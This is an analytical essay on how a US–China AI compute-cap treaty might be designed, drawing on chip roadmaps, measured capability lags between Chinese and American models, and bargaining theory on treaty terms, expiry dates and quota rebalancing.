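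Better designs also need factories that can make them. McGuire, a former US official who argues for keeping American export controls, compared the plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. The chips Huawei planned for 2026 had less processing power than its best existing chip. He suggests that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer, was struggling because the controls deny it the machines it needs to make more advanced chips. If so, AI that improves circuit layouts would help Huawei only a little until SMIC's factories improve.

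In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) separate three feedback loops, through software, chip technology and chip production, and argue that each could make AI progress accelerate even without the others. Together, the three might raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. This is an estimate of the total possible increase, including from software, so it gives no growth rate for a five-year agreement. They expect the hardware loops to start more slowly. They also expect an intelligence explosion using all three loops to spread power over many countries and industries, while one in software alone would tend to concentrate it in one country or company.

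The delays protect the weaker side most under a short cap. If two states begin to use different AI design tools on the day they sign, hardly any of the resulting chips will be in data centres two years later. Five years is enough time for two or three generations of chips.

### How the unit of the cap decides

The table compares what better chips and better software would add under four kinds of quota while the cap is in force.

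| What the quota limits | Effect of a better chip | Effect of better software for the same chip |
|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | No extra operations, but lower costs | No extra operations |
| Rated processing power, such as H100-equivalents | No extra rated power | More useful work from the same rating |
| Number of chips | More compute | More useful work from each chip |
| Electricity | More compute if the chip does more work per watt | More useful work per watt |

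The difference can be far larger than 10%. McGuire estimates that the best American chips of 2025 have about five times the processing power of the best Chinese ones. If each country had the same number of these chips, the United States would have about five times the compute. The ratio would be smaller if each used the same amount of electricity, because powerful chips also draw more power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in 2025 that Huawei's largest system used 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's comparable one. The two comparisons use slightly different measures, but under a treaty that gave each side "equal compute", the United States could have roughly 5, 2.3 or 1 times China's compute, depending on whether the treaty equalized the number of chips, electricity or processing power.

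If the treaty sets its quota in chips, it must also define a chip. Manufacturers increasingly join several pieces of silicon in one package, and Nvidia's plans for 2027 include a package with four large pieces. If the treaty counts packages, a state can raise its compute by putting more silicon in each one.

Suppose that two states may each hold a million chips and that both start with identical ones. The first state's newest chips improve by 40% a year and the second's by 30%. For comparison, Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips do about 40% more work per watt each year. If both states replaced every chip at the end of each year, after five years the first would have 1.4⁵, or 5.38, times its original compute, and the second would have 1.3⁵, or 3.71, times. The first state would then have 1.45 times as much compute as the second.

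Few states would replace everything so quickly. In the second row of the next table, each side replaces a fifth of its chips every year. The third row adds the assumption that the first two years' chips are already in the pipeline when the cap begins, so both sides' chips improve by 30% in those years and the rates differ only afterwards. The last column shows the effect on algorithms, with r at 1, λ at 0.5, a follower whose efficiency initially triples every year, and no copying.

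| Assumption | First state's compute | Second state's compute | Ratio of compute after five years | Ratio of algorithmic efficiency after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips replaced every year | 5.38 | 3.71 | 1.45 | 1.91 |
| One-fifth replaced every year | 3.06 | 2.35 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| One-fifth replaced, rates differ from the third year | 2.66 | 2.35 | 1.13 | 1.07 |

In the second row, the states start equal, but after five years their algorithms differ by about as much as if one state had held a constant 10% edge in operations. The advantage in compute passes 10% in the third year and is still growing when the cap expires. A negotiator who had won equal numbers of chips would by then have lost much of the benefit of equality. With the realistic delay in the third row, the loss is much smaller.

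Actual rates could differ by far more than the example's 40% and 30%. McGuire calculates from the companies' 2025 plans that the best American chip's lead over the best Chinese one would grow from five times to seventeen times by the second half of 2027. That is a 3.4-fold change in about two years, compared with 1.16-fold in the example. Most of the change reflects manufacturing and export controls, and there is no sign that AI design tools played a large part. Trade could close the gap if a treaty limited only the number of chips and the United States allowed China to buy American ones, because China would do best to fill its quota with those.

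A quota in processing power removes most of this advantage, but only if it measures performance correctly. Some chips have nearly the same processing power but differ in memory bandwidth, the speed at which they fetch data, which matters a great deal for running finished models. Nvidia's H200 improves on the H100 mainly in memory bandwidth, so a state could swap H100s for H200s and gain useful compute with almost no change in its H100-equivalents.

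A chip's actual performance can also differ from its rated performance. Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated close to the H100, but researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that it performed only 60% as well. If inspectors counted the two chips as equal, a Chinese quota of 100 Ascend chips would provide only as much computing power as 60 H100s. China would then have good reason to demand that inspectors measure chips' performance in use. It could also try to improve the Ascend's performance with better software, the kind of work where AI coding agents have made their clearest gains.

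## Country records on AI capability gaps and economic growth

No country has yet been subject to a compute cap, but for several years the United States has had a much bigger compute advantage over China than any treaty is likely to allow. Most measurements put Chinese AI models four to ten months behind American ones. If such an advantage compounds quickly, they should be years behind by now. Researchers disagree about whether the gap is growing.

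### The size of the American advantage

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) estimates that the United States has 9 to 12 times China's AI compute, weighting each country's chips by effectiveness. China's chips are hard to count. The Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000, and estimates of smuggling are just as uncertain.

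Chinese companies also use chips outside China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, on American chips they could not legally import. American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A ratio based only on where the chips are would therefore overstate the American advantage.

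The ratio could also change quickly. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, but only 10 times as much if it continued. The United States has since decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Rules from January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do, which Phillips-Robins and Tan think could amount to two million chips.

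The ratio between countries can also differ from the ratio between their laboratories. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that frontier laboratories did not yet use most AI compute. The compute they don't use serves other companies and does little for frontier research, so the leading American laboratories' research advantage might be well above or below tenfold.

### How many months behind

Many of the measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so the comparison is a rough substitute for one between the two countries. But Chinese firms also keep some of their best models closed.

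On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Epoch AI first found that open-weight models lagged by three months on average, and later found a lag of four months for the period since January 2026.

Two government bodies run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models on five subjects, including mathematics and software engineering. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Finally, *How far behind are open models* combines 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with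 private questions.

| Source and period | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight and closed | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 on average |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Open-weight and closed, hacking tasks | 6 to 10 |
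| AISI, models from April to June 2026 | Open-weight and closed, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American frontier | about 8 |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open-weight and closed, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open-weight and closed, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

There is no clear trend in the gap. The increase Epoch AI found, from three months to four, is small. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. AISI found that the gap had narrowed, but it tested only two recent models. It also warns that open-weight models may not match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the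 Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at turning software flaws into working attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### What a lag in months leaves out

CAISI's scores show that a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. An extra 400 points on its scale means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time.

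The American frontier had thus risen by about 460 points in eight months. If it later rose twice as fast while Chinese models stayed eight months behind, the gap would double to 920 points, even though the lag in months had not changed. The Chinese model's success rate on such a task would then fall to about 0.5%.

These lags are also backward-looking. They measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open-weight model, which is the calendar lag in the growth models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of hard benchmarks, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score.

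If the leader has recently sped up, a backward-looking lag therefore won't show it until the follower reaches the level where the speed-up began. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace covers exactly the period these measurements miss, and part of that finding comes from models Anthropic hasn't released.

Release dates add noise to measured capability gaps, since companies publish models only every few weeks or months. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it was about six points behind the best American model in Epoch AI's table. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly eight points. Because of this noise, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

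The choice of benchmark makes a larger difference. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its own tests in advance, and some of their questions were private. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro scored 96% and 90% on well-known science questions, but 78% and 44% on CAISI's private software test. Similarly, GLM-5.2's developer placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test it could not have seen in training.

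Other errors make models look weaker than they are. Testers with private questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try to get their best performance.

GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short hacking tasks, but on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. But research also consists of long chains of steps, so the average lag may understate how far behind Chinese models are as research assistants.

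### Why the gap is not larger

A country with a tenth of its rival's compute should lag somewhat even if both use identical algorithms. If the compute used in training runs and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, roughly the rates that Cunningham and colleagues use for chips and algorithms, effective training compute grows ninefold a year. The country with less compute then reaches each level about a year late. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar estimate of one to two years. The average Chinese lag of seven months is shorter than both estimates.

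If the advantage also compounded through research, the lag should be even longer. Suppose the compute ratio had been ten to one since the start of 2023, both countries' compute tripled every year, λ is 0.5, and nobody copied anything. Chinese algorithms would then have been about 19 months behind by mid-2026, before counting the effect of smaller training runs.

Part of the answer may be that the ratio took time to build up. Chips last for several years, and Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the United States tightened its rules in 2023. Extra compute may also help research less than λ = 0.5 implies. Barnett's catalogue is consistent with that, because it includes many important innovations that needed very little compute.

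Weak research feedback can explain why a seven-month lag has not been decisive, but not why the lag is only seven months. In the growth models, feedback makes each month of lag matter more but doesn't lengthen the lag. The record also comes from years of weak feedback, so it doesn't show what the same lag would mean once AI does much of the research.

That leaves copying. Its most disputed form is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic says that Chinese labs create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. The student model gets part of the benefit of the compute that went into its teacher, but that compute doesn't appear in the student's own training budget.

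Epoch AI's table contains a possible example in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If efficiency triples each year, it would have improved only about 1.7-fold in that time. Distillation might explain the rest of the difference in compute, but so might better Chinese algorithms, training aimed at the benchmarks, or an inaccurate compute estimate.

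Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress. He argued that it can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese laboratories' papers. These laboratories are short of chips and have worked hard on efficiency. They use models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, forms of attention (the mechanism that relates words to each other) that need less computation, and less precise numbers that take up less memory.

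The prices in AISI's tests are consistent with this. Tasks that both models could solve reliably cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Prices include profit margins and subsidies, so they are a poor measure of compute. But if even part of the difference reflects efficiency, the efficiency advantage could matter more under a cap than a 10% larger quota, because the more efficient side could run more AI researchers on the same chips.

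Knowledge also spreads when researchers move between countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. The Next Web (2026) reports that 89% fewer AI scholars moved to the United States than in 2017, with most of the fall coming in the last year. As fewer researchers move, less knowledge spreads this way and more of China's talent stays in China.

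Smuggling moves compute rather than knowledge. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If much compute is smuggled, the real compute gap is smaller than the official one, which would explain some of what looks like successful copying.

Solving the diffusion formula for the copying rate gives a rough idea of how much copying it would take to produce the actual record. At r = 1 and λ = 0.5, a tenfold edge is compatible with a steady seven-month lag if copying alone would halve any gap in about ten months. At that rate, a 10% edge would eventually leave the leader's algorithms only about 6% more efficient than the follower's. This is a guess about one period, when the leading companies sold access to their models and one side published much of its work.

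### The claim that a longer lead is possible

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if it stopped chip smuggling, remote access to banned chips, and distillation. The argument relies on the research feedback loop, through which "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage".

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies because Chinese laboratories compete with it, often at far lower prices, and use its products to build their own through distillation. That doesn't make the claim wrong, and some of its evidence comes from executives at Chinese laboratories, who also say that a shortage of compute is holding them back.

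Much of the claimed lead does not require compounding. On the arithmetic above, a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of about 12 months if both sides use identical algorithms, and a ratio of 31 to 1 would give about 19 months. A lead of 12 to 24 months could therefore appear just because the loopholes closed and Chinese training runs stayed small. Only a lead that kept growing while the compute ratio stayed the same would be good evidence of compounding. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario for 2028, the lead grows, but the compute gap grows too.

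Chan agrees that export controls have slowed China in the short term, but doubts that they can do so for long, because they also pushed China's government and companies to build their own supply chain. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, up from at most 10% before 2023, when Nvidia alone held at least 90%. Anthropic sees little evidence that this effort will threaten the American lead in chips, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both views can be right, since Huawei might grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia.

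By the same arithmetic, a cap would add a small lag for a state with slightly less compute. A state with 10% less training compute but the same algorithms is about two weeks behind without a cap. Under a cap, it would be about a month behind, because training runs would stop growing and it could make up the difference only with better algorithms.

### Secrecy and inspections

The record of the last few years might not apply under a cap, because an agreement could change how easily knowledge spreads. Distillation requires access to the stronger model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and if companies used their best models mainly for their own research, outsiders would have fewer answers to train on. Chinese laboratories are also publishing less, and Anthropic notes that they increasingly keep their best models to themselves, so American researchers would learn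 less from them too.

Inspections could widen or narrow a capability gap. If inspectors register every chip, smuggling and secret data centres become much harder, and a state that had relied on them would have to keep to its declared quota. *Introducing Plan A* describes guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that stealing a model over the network would take decades. But the same plan would let each side's auditors inspect the other's data centres and let everyone in the world use the resulting models, so a rival could learn a great deal without stealing anything.

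The size of the gap therefore depends partly on what inspectors can see. Confirming only how many operations a data centre performs keeps algorithmic secrets safe and slows copying. The follower learns more if inspectors can see what the operations are for, but the leader then has a stronger reason to refuse. A weaker state might sensibly accept a slightly smaller quota in return for access to its rival's models.

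### Economies growing at 150% and 100% a year

Income could also widen the gap. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander warns that uncontrolled growth could start another arms race, using the example of the American economy growing by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%.

In the example, both economies would grow extraordinarily fast as the ninefold gap opened. After ten years, the American economy would be about 9,500 times as large as at the start, and the Chinese economy about 1,000 times. The example assumes that both start at the same size and keep up these rates for the whole decade without running short of energy, land or minerals. It also assumes that the faster economy's methods and investment don't spread to the slower one.

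The rates might differ if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a possibility Tom Davidson raised in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the square root of the economy's size. For one economy to grow at 150% while another grows at 100%, the first would already have to be 2.25 times as large as the second, so they could not have started at the same size.

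Under the same rule, a small advantage would become a large one only during explosive economic growth, which would be obvious to both governments while it was happening. If one economy is 10% larger than another and the smaller one begins by growing at 3% a year, the larger one's lead rises to only about 11% in five years. If the smaller one begins at 30% a year, the lead rises to about 51%, but the smaller economy also grows sixteenfold.

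There was no sign in 2025 or early 2026 of a link between AI capability gaps and economic growth. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the recent rise in American productivity had begun four or five years earlier, and that the effects of generative AI had hardly started to appear. By official figures, China's economy grew by about 5% in 2025 and America's by about 2%, although China had a tenth of the compute. Countries that are catching up often grow faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

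AI's productivity gains are much larger on individual tasks than across the economy. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports gains of 14% to 50% in customer support, software development and marketing. The economy-wide gains are small because few firms use AI intensively. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7% used AI significantly, and 27% did not use it at all.

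Forecasts cited by the Council on Foreign Relations can be used to estimate how much a larger compute quota under a treaty would add to economic growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that existing models could add 1.8% a year to American labour productivity for a decade. If these gains were proportional to the compute quota, which is a generous assumption, a 10% larger quota would make the economy about 0.9% larger after five years on Anthropic's estimate, but less than 0.1% larger even after ten years on Acemoglu's.

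Those estimates concern AI that helps office workers, and AI that could run factories might do far more. But its benefits would also depend on who had the factories. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States and has an extensive supply chain for robots. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models that are a year or two behind and winning by putting them to use sooner. The United States leads in models, but a Microsoft study of the second half of 2025 ranked it 24th by the share of people using generative AI.

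### What money buys when compute is fixed

Without a compute cap, the most direct use of extra income is to buy more chips. Private AI investment in the United States was $286 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure, according to Caixin Global, though Chinese government funds make up part of the difference. A cap on total compute prevents a country from using money to get more compute, but money can still help in several other ways.

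A rich state with less compute than its rival can try to compensate by hiring researchers. Meta reportedly made individual job offers of up to $1 billion in 2025, so a rich state could outbid a poorer one for the people it most wanted, who would bring some of the rival's knowledge with them. If compute and researchers have equal weight in research and can partly replace each other, as in a Cobb–Douglas function, 10% more researchers would offset a 10% compute disadvantage. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more compute.

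A government could also pay an AI company to move chips from customers to research. The company needs revenue from customers, which limits how much compute it can spare for experiments. If the government covered the lost revenue, the share of the country's quota used for research could rise from 20% to 40%. That would double its research compute, and with λ at 0.5, research would go about 1.4 times as fast. A 10% larger quota would make research only 1.05 times as fast. A richer state with the smaller quota could therefore overtake its rival, unless the treaty fixes the split between customers and research.

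A state might rent compute in a third country, as Chinese companies already do. This would defeat the quota entirely if the treaty counted chips by where they are located rather than by who uses them. American law has the same gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close it, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

A state's largest purchases under a compute cap might be to prepare for the cap's end. Power stations, chip factories and empty data centres use no compute, so a quota on compute doesn't limit them. According to Chan, Chinese manufacturers aim to increase their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Under a cap, a state could build such capacity and leave much of it idle. Its rival would see no change in the compute ratio for five years, then perhaps a very large change within months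 of the cap ending.

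## Bargaining theory on short terms, expiry dates and rebalancing

A government that expects its rival to pull ahead during a cap, or to surge when the cap ends, may refuse to sign even if the cap would benefit both sides today. Political scientists have studied this problem mostly as a question about war. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so some division should usually leave both better off than war would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and argued that essentially two things stop rational states from reaching them. States have private information about their strength and resolve, which they have reasons to misrepresent. They also cannot always commit to keeping a bargain once it no longer suits them.

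An expected gap creates a commitment problem. Suppose two states are equally strong, and a war would destroy a tenth of everything at stake. Each can expect 45% of the original total from fighting, so both prefer any split between 45:55 and 55:45. If one of them later becomes strong enough to win four wars out of five, it can expect 72% from fighting and will not settle for less. It would be willing to promise today to stay at 50%. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states know that the promise will not bind the rising state once it is dominant, so the declining state may attack while its chances are still even. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to AI and argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war shortly before one state develops superintelligence.

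### How large a shift blocks a deal

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculates how fast power must shift for bargaining to fail. In his model, two states divide a pie of size 1 in every period. The discount factor δ is the value of next period's pie relative to this period's (δ meant the copying rate in the growth models). The whole stream of pies is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what states 1 and 2 could each lock in by fighting at time t. State 1 is growing stronger.

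To keep the peace, state 1 has to give state 2 at least M₂(t). It can hand over all of the current pie. From the next period on, however, it will never accept less than M₁(t+1), so it can credibly promise no more than B − M₁(t+1) of the future. Bargaining fails if M₂(t) is larger than 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)], which Powell rearranges into

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left-hand side is the growth in state 1's power, and the right-hand side is what the two states save by not fighting. If fighting destroys a share d of the pie, state 1's chance of winning rises by Δ, and both states are very patient, the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d.

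To apply this to a compute cap, we treat one period as one treaty term, during which nobody can reopen the deal. We assume each state's chance of prevailing equals its share of the two states' combined AI workforce. With equal algorithms and compute quotas of 110 and 100, the leader's chance starts at 52.4%. The table uses the growth models with λ at 0.5, no copying, and a follower whose efficiency initially triples every year.

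| Returns to research (r) | Rise in the leader's chance over two years (percentage points) | Rise over ten years (percentage points) | A two-year deal fails if fighting destroys less than | A ten-year deal fails if fighting destroys less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 12.9 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| 1.2 | 3.3 | 47.6 | 3.2% | 32% |

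If fighting would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, the two-year deal survives in every row. The ten-year deal survives if r is 0.8 but fails if r is 1, and nobody can currently tell those two values apart. The results also depend on how decisive an AI advantage is. If the odds of winning rose with the cube of the workforce ratio, then at r = 1 a two-year deal would fail when fighting destroys less than 7% of what is at stake, and a ten-year deal would fail when it destroys less than 23%.

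The short form of the condition overstates the danger of long terms because it treats the benefits of a single term as negligible. If both states discount the future by 2% a year, the ten-year deal at r = 1 fails only when fighting destroys less than about 1%. This threshold is lower than the short form's because Powell's rising state can give its rival the entire pie for those ten years. No government would concede that much, but smaller concessions, such as access to the leader's best models, would make a long deal easier to accept.

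The condition also assumes that the weaker state can secure a lasting benefit by acting now. Sabotaging the rival's data centres might do that, but refusing to sign would not. A state with a tenth of its rival's compute would fall behind faster in an open race than under quotas of 110 and 100, which is roughly why *AI 2040* expects China to sign. An expected gap blocks the deal only if the weaker state thinks it could do better by force or win the race.

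### Concessions that change the next negotiation

A state that wins more compute in one negotiation is stronger in the next. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models the same problem with territory. In each round, one state announces a new border and the other accepts it or fights. The odds of winning a war depend on how much land each state already holds. If small transfers change those odds only slightly, the second state in the model never fights, even though more demands will follow, because each demand is too small to be worth a war.

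How far this goes depends on how much a state's share of the territory affects its chance of winning a war. Suppose the states bargain once a year with a discount factor of 0.95, and the state accepting the demands would lose as much from a war as the whole territory is worth in a year. If each state's chance of winning equals its share, the state making the demands gains a quarter of a percentage point of territory a year. Starting from 52.4%, it would need about 190 years to take everything. If an extra percentage point of territory adds only half a point to the chance of winning, the division settles at 60:40 from almost any starting position. If it adds two points, a state that starts at 52.4% and makes the demands eventually takes everything.

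War becomes possible if the odds of winning jump, for instance because a small concession of land includes a mountain pass. In Powell's version of the model, fighting destroys a share d of the benefits, and only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) is sure to cause fighting, or 11 percentage points if d is a tenth. Negotiators can keep the quotas from causing such a jump, since they can divide compute as finely as they like, but research could still cause one, for instance by producing a model that can disable the other side's air defences.

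In these models, an agreement can avoid a breakdown at every step and still leave one side with almost nothing.

### When a rival's gain is a threat

A state that benefits from a cap might still object that its rival benefits more. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, says this is a "relative-gains problem" only if the state fears that its rival will later use the extra strength to coerce it militarily or economically. Otherwise the state is just haggling for a larger share. He looked at two studies of trade talks that others had cited as evidence of relative-gains fears, and found little sign that the governments were worried about coercion.

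By this test, much of the economic gap should not stop a government from signing. On a generous estimate, a 10% larger quota would make the rival's economy 0.9% larger after five years, which would give it little power to coerce anyone. The rival could use a lead in hacking directly, however. The weaker state could therefore accept a wider gap if it had secure ways to defend itself or retaliate.

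### Short terms

Besides giving the gap less time to grow, a short term lowers the stakes of the first bargain. Suppose both states want the 110-unit quota. The prize for winning it is the difference between a state's share of the AI workforce when it has the edge and its share when its rival does. With r at 1, this difference adds up to about 0.15 years' worth of everything at stake over a two-year deal and about 1.8 years' worth over a ten-year deal, so making the deal five times as long makes the prize about twelve times as large.

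Fearon's 1998 model shows why larger stakes can delay agreement. Two states must choose between two deals, one worth x to state 1 and the other worth y, with x larger than y. Each holds out for the deal it prefers, and until one gives in, they pay costs of c₁ and c₂ a year for having no agreement. If i is the discount rate and neither gives in at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (i · [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

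With i at 5% and each cost at 0.5, the expected delay is about six months if the larger quota is worth 52.4% of the total and the smaller one 47.6%. If both governments expect feedback to turn the edge into a split of 65.3 to 34.7, the expected delay rises to 3.6 years. These figures are for agreements of indefinite length. Fearon adds that when cooperation can last only for a fixed time, a shorter period leads to quicker agreement on average.

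He offers only rough evidence for this. Border disputes and civil wars, whose settlements are supposed to last, often drag on for years, while governments frequently settle short-term matters such as joint action on exchange rates. The model also allows just two deals, whereas real negotiators could propose others, such as 105 to 100. In simpler models where states can make any offer and know each other's interests, they agree immediately.

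The long future that makes states bargain hard also gives them a reason to comply. Suppose cooperation gives a state z a year, cheating gives it a, and a collapsed agreement costs it c. If the other side needs a time τ (tau) to detect cheating and then abandons the agreement for good, the state will comply as long as

i · τ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

If a is 2, c is 0.5, i is 5% and the benefits are split equally (z = 0.5), an agreement with no end date survives as long as detection takes no more than 10.2 years. The limit falls to 9.9 years for a state that receives 47.6% of the benefits, and to 8.3 years for one that receives 34.7%. A 10% quota edge therefore hardly weakens the smaller state's reason to comply, but a large expected gap weakens it noticeably.

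A fixed term has a much larger effect. Suppose inspectors detect cheating within six months and nobody expects the agreement to be renewed. On the same figures, ignoring discounting, cheating yields more than cooperating once less than 15 months remain. Over exactly 15 months, a cheat gains 2 a year for six months and then loses 0.5 a year, which adds up to the same total as honest cooperation. That period is an eighth of a ten-year treaty and most of a two-year one.

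A new term also doesn't erase what the leader has learned. Five two-year treaties with quotas of 110 and 100 produce the same gap as one ten-year treaty with those quotas. The follower can ask for a better deal every two years, but its share of the AI workforce has fallen from 47.6% to 45% by the first renewal and to 42.4% by the second. Each loss may be too small to justify walking out, as in Fearon's territorial model. Short terms make it easier to sign a cap, but they don't by themselves stop the gap from growing.

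### Expiry dates

A sunset clause protects the parties against a bad forecast. Suppose they sign believing that r is 0.8, which would make the leader's algorithms 1.17 times as efficient as the follower's after five years and 1.25 times after ten. If r is really 1.2, they would be 1.66 times as efficient after five years and thousands of times as efficient after ten. Expiry after five years would free the follower from the cap before the gap grew that large, but it would also free the leader. The clause is therefore valuable only if the follower's prospects are better outside the cap than inside it. A state that could then buy only a tenth as many chips as its rival would gain little from leaving.

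Each side also has reason to prepare for the expiry date. If a chip factory takes three years to build, a state that wants one ready when a five-year cap ends must start by the end of the second year. Its rival may take the construction as a sign that the state doesn't intend to renew, and start building too. Both might have preferred renewal at the beginning, but the more they invest in expansion, the less attractive renewal becomes.

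Game theorists also have a more extreme argument against known end dates. Suppose everyone knows that the cap will end for good after ten years. On the figures above, neither side has reason to comply in the last 15 months. Both foresee this, so cooperation will in effect end 15 months early, which removes the reason to comply in the 15 months before that. Eight such steps cover the full ten years, so cooperation never begins.

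Fearon attaches little practical importance to this result, because small changes to the assumptions can overturn it. For example, the possibility of renewal makes the parties unsure which period will be the last. A state that cheats during the final six months gains 0.75, because it receives 2 a year instead of 0.5. If the cheating is later discovered and prevents renewal, the state loses future cooperation worth 1 a year. Assuming the same chance of renewal each time and no discounting, the state does better by not cheating if that chance is above 27% for two-year terms, or 7% for ten-year terms. A modest chance of renewal is therefore enough in both cases, though it must be higher for short terms.

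The uncertainty about renewal has to last almost until the end. If a government must give two years' notice that it will not renew, both sides will spend those two years knowing the cap is ending. A shorter notice period gives them less time to cheat, but also less time to negotiate a replacement.

An expiry date can help negotiators by forcing a decision. Fearon describes how governments made the key concessions in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Deadlines the negotiators had set for themselves had been largely useless. In the later Uruguay Round, however, even deadlines set by Congress passed without agreement. An expiry date on a compute cap can force a decision only if governments believe the cap will lapse, and that belief also encourages them to prepare for its end.

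### Rebalancing

Changing the quotas during the agreement addresses the gap most directly. After five years at 110 to 100 with r at 1, the leader's algorithms are 1.31 times as efficient as the follower's. Equal quotas from then on would stop the ratio from growing but wouldn't reduce it. To bring the two states level again without copying, the treaty would have to reverse the quotas, giving the leader 100 units and the follower 110 for another five years. The reversal works for any value of r, as long as neither state's efficiency has become infinite, because in the growth models extra compute only changes how fast a state moves along the same path.

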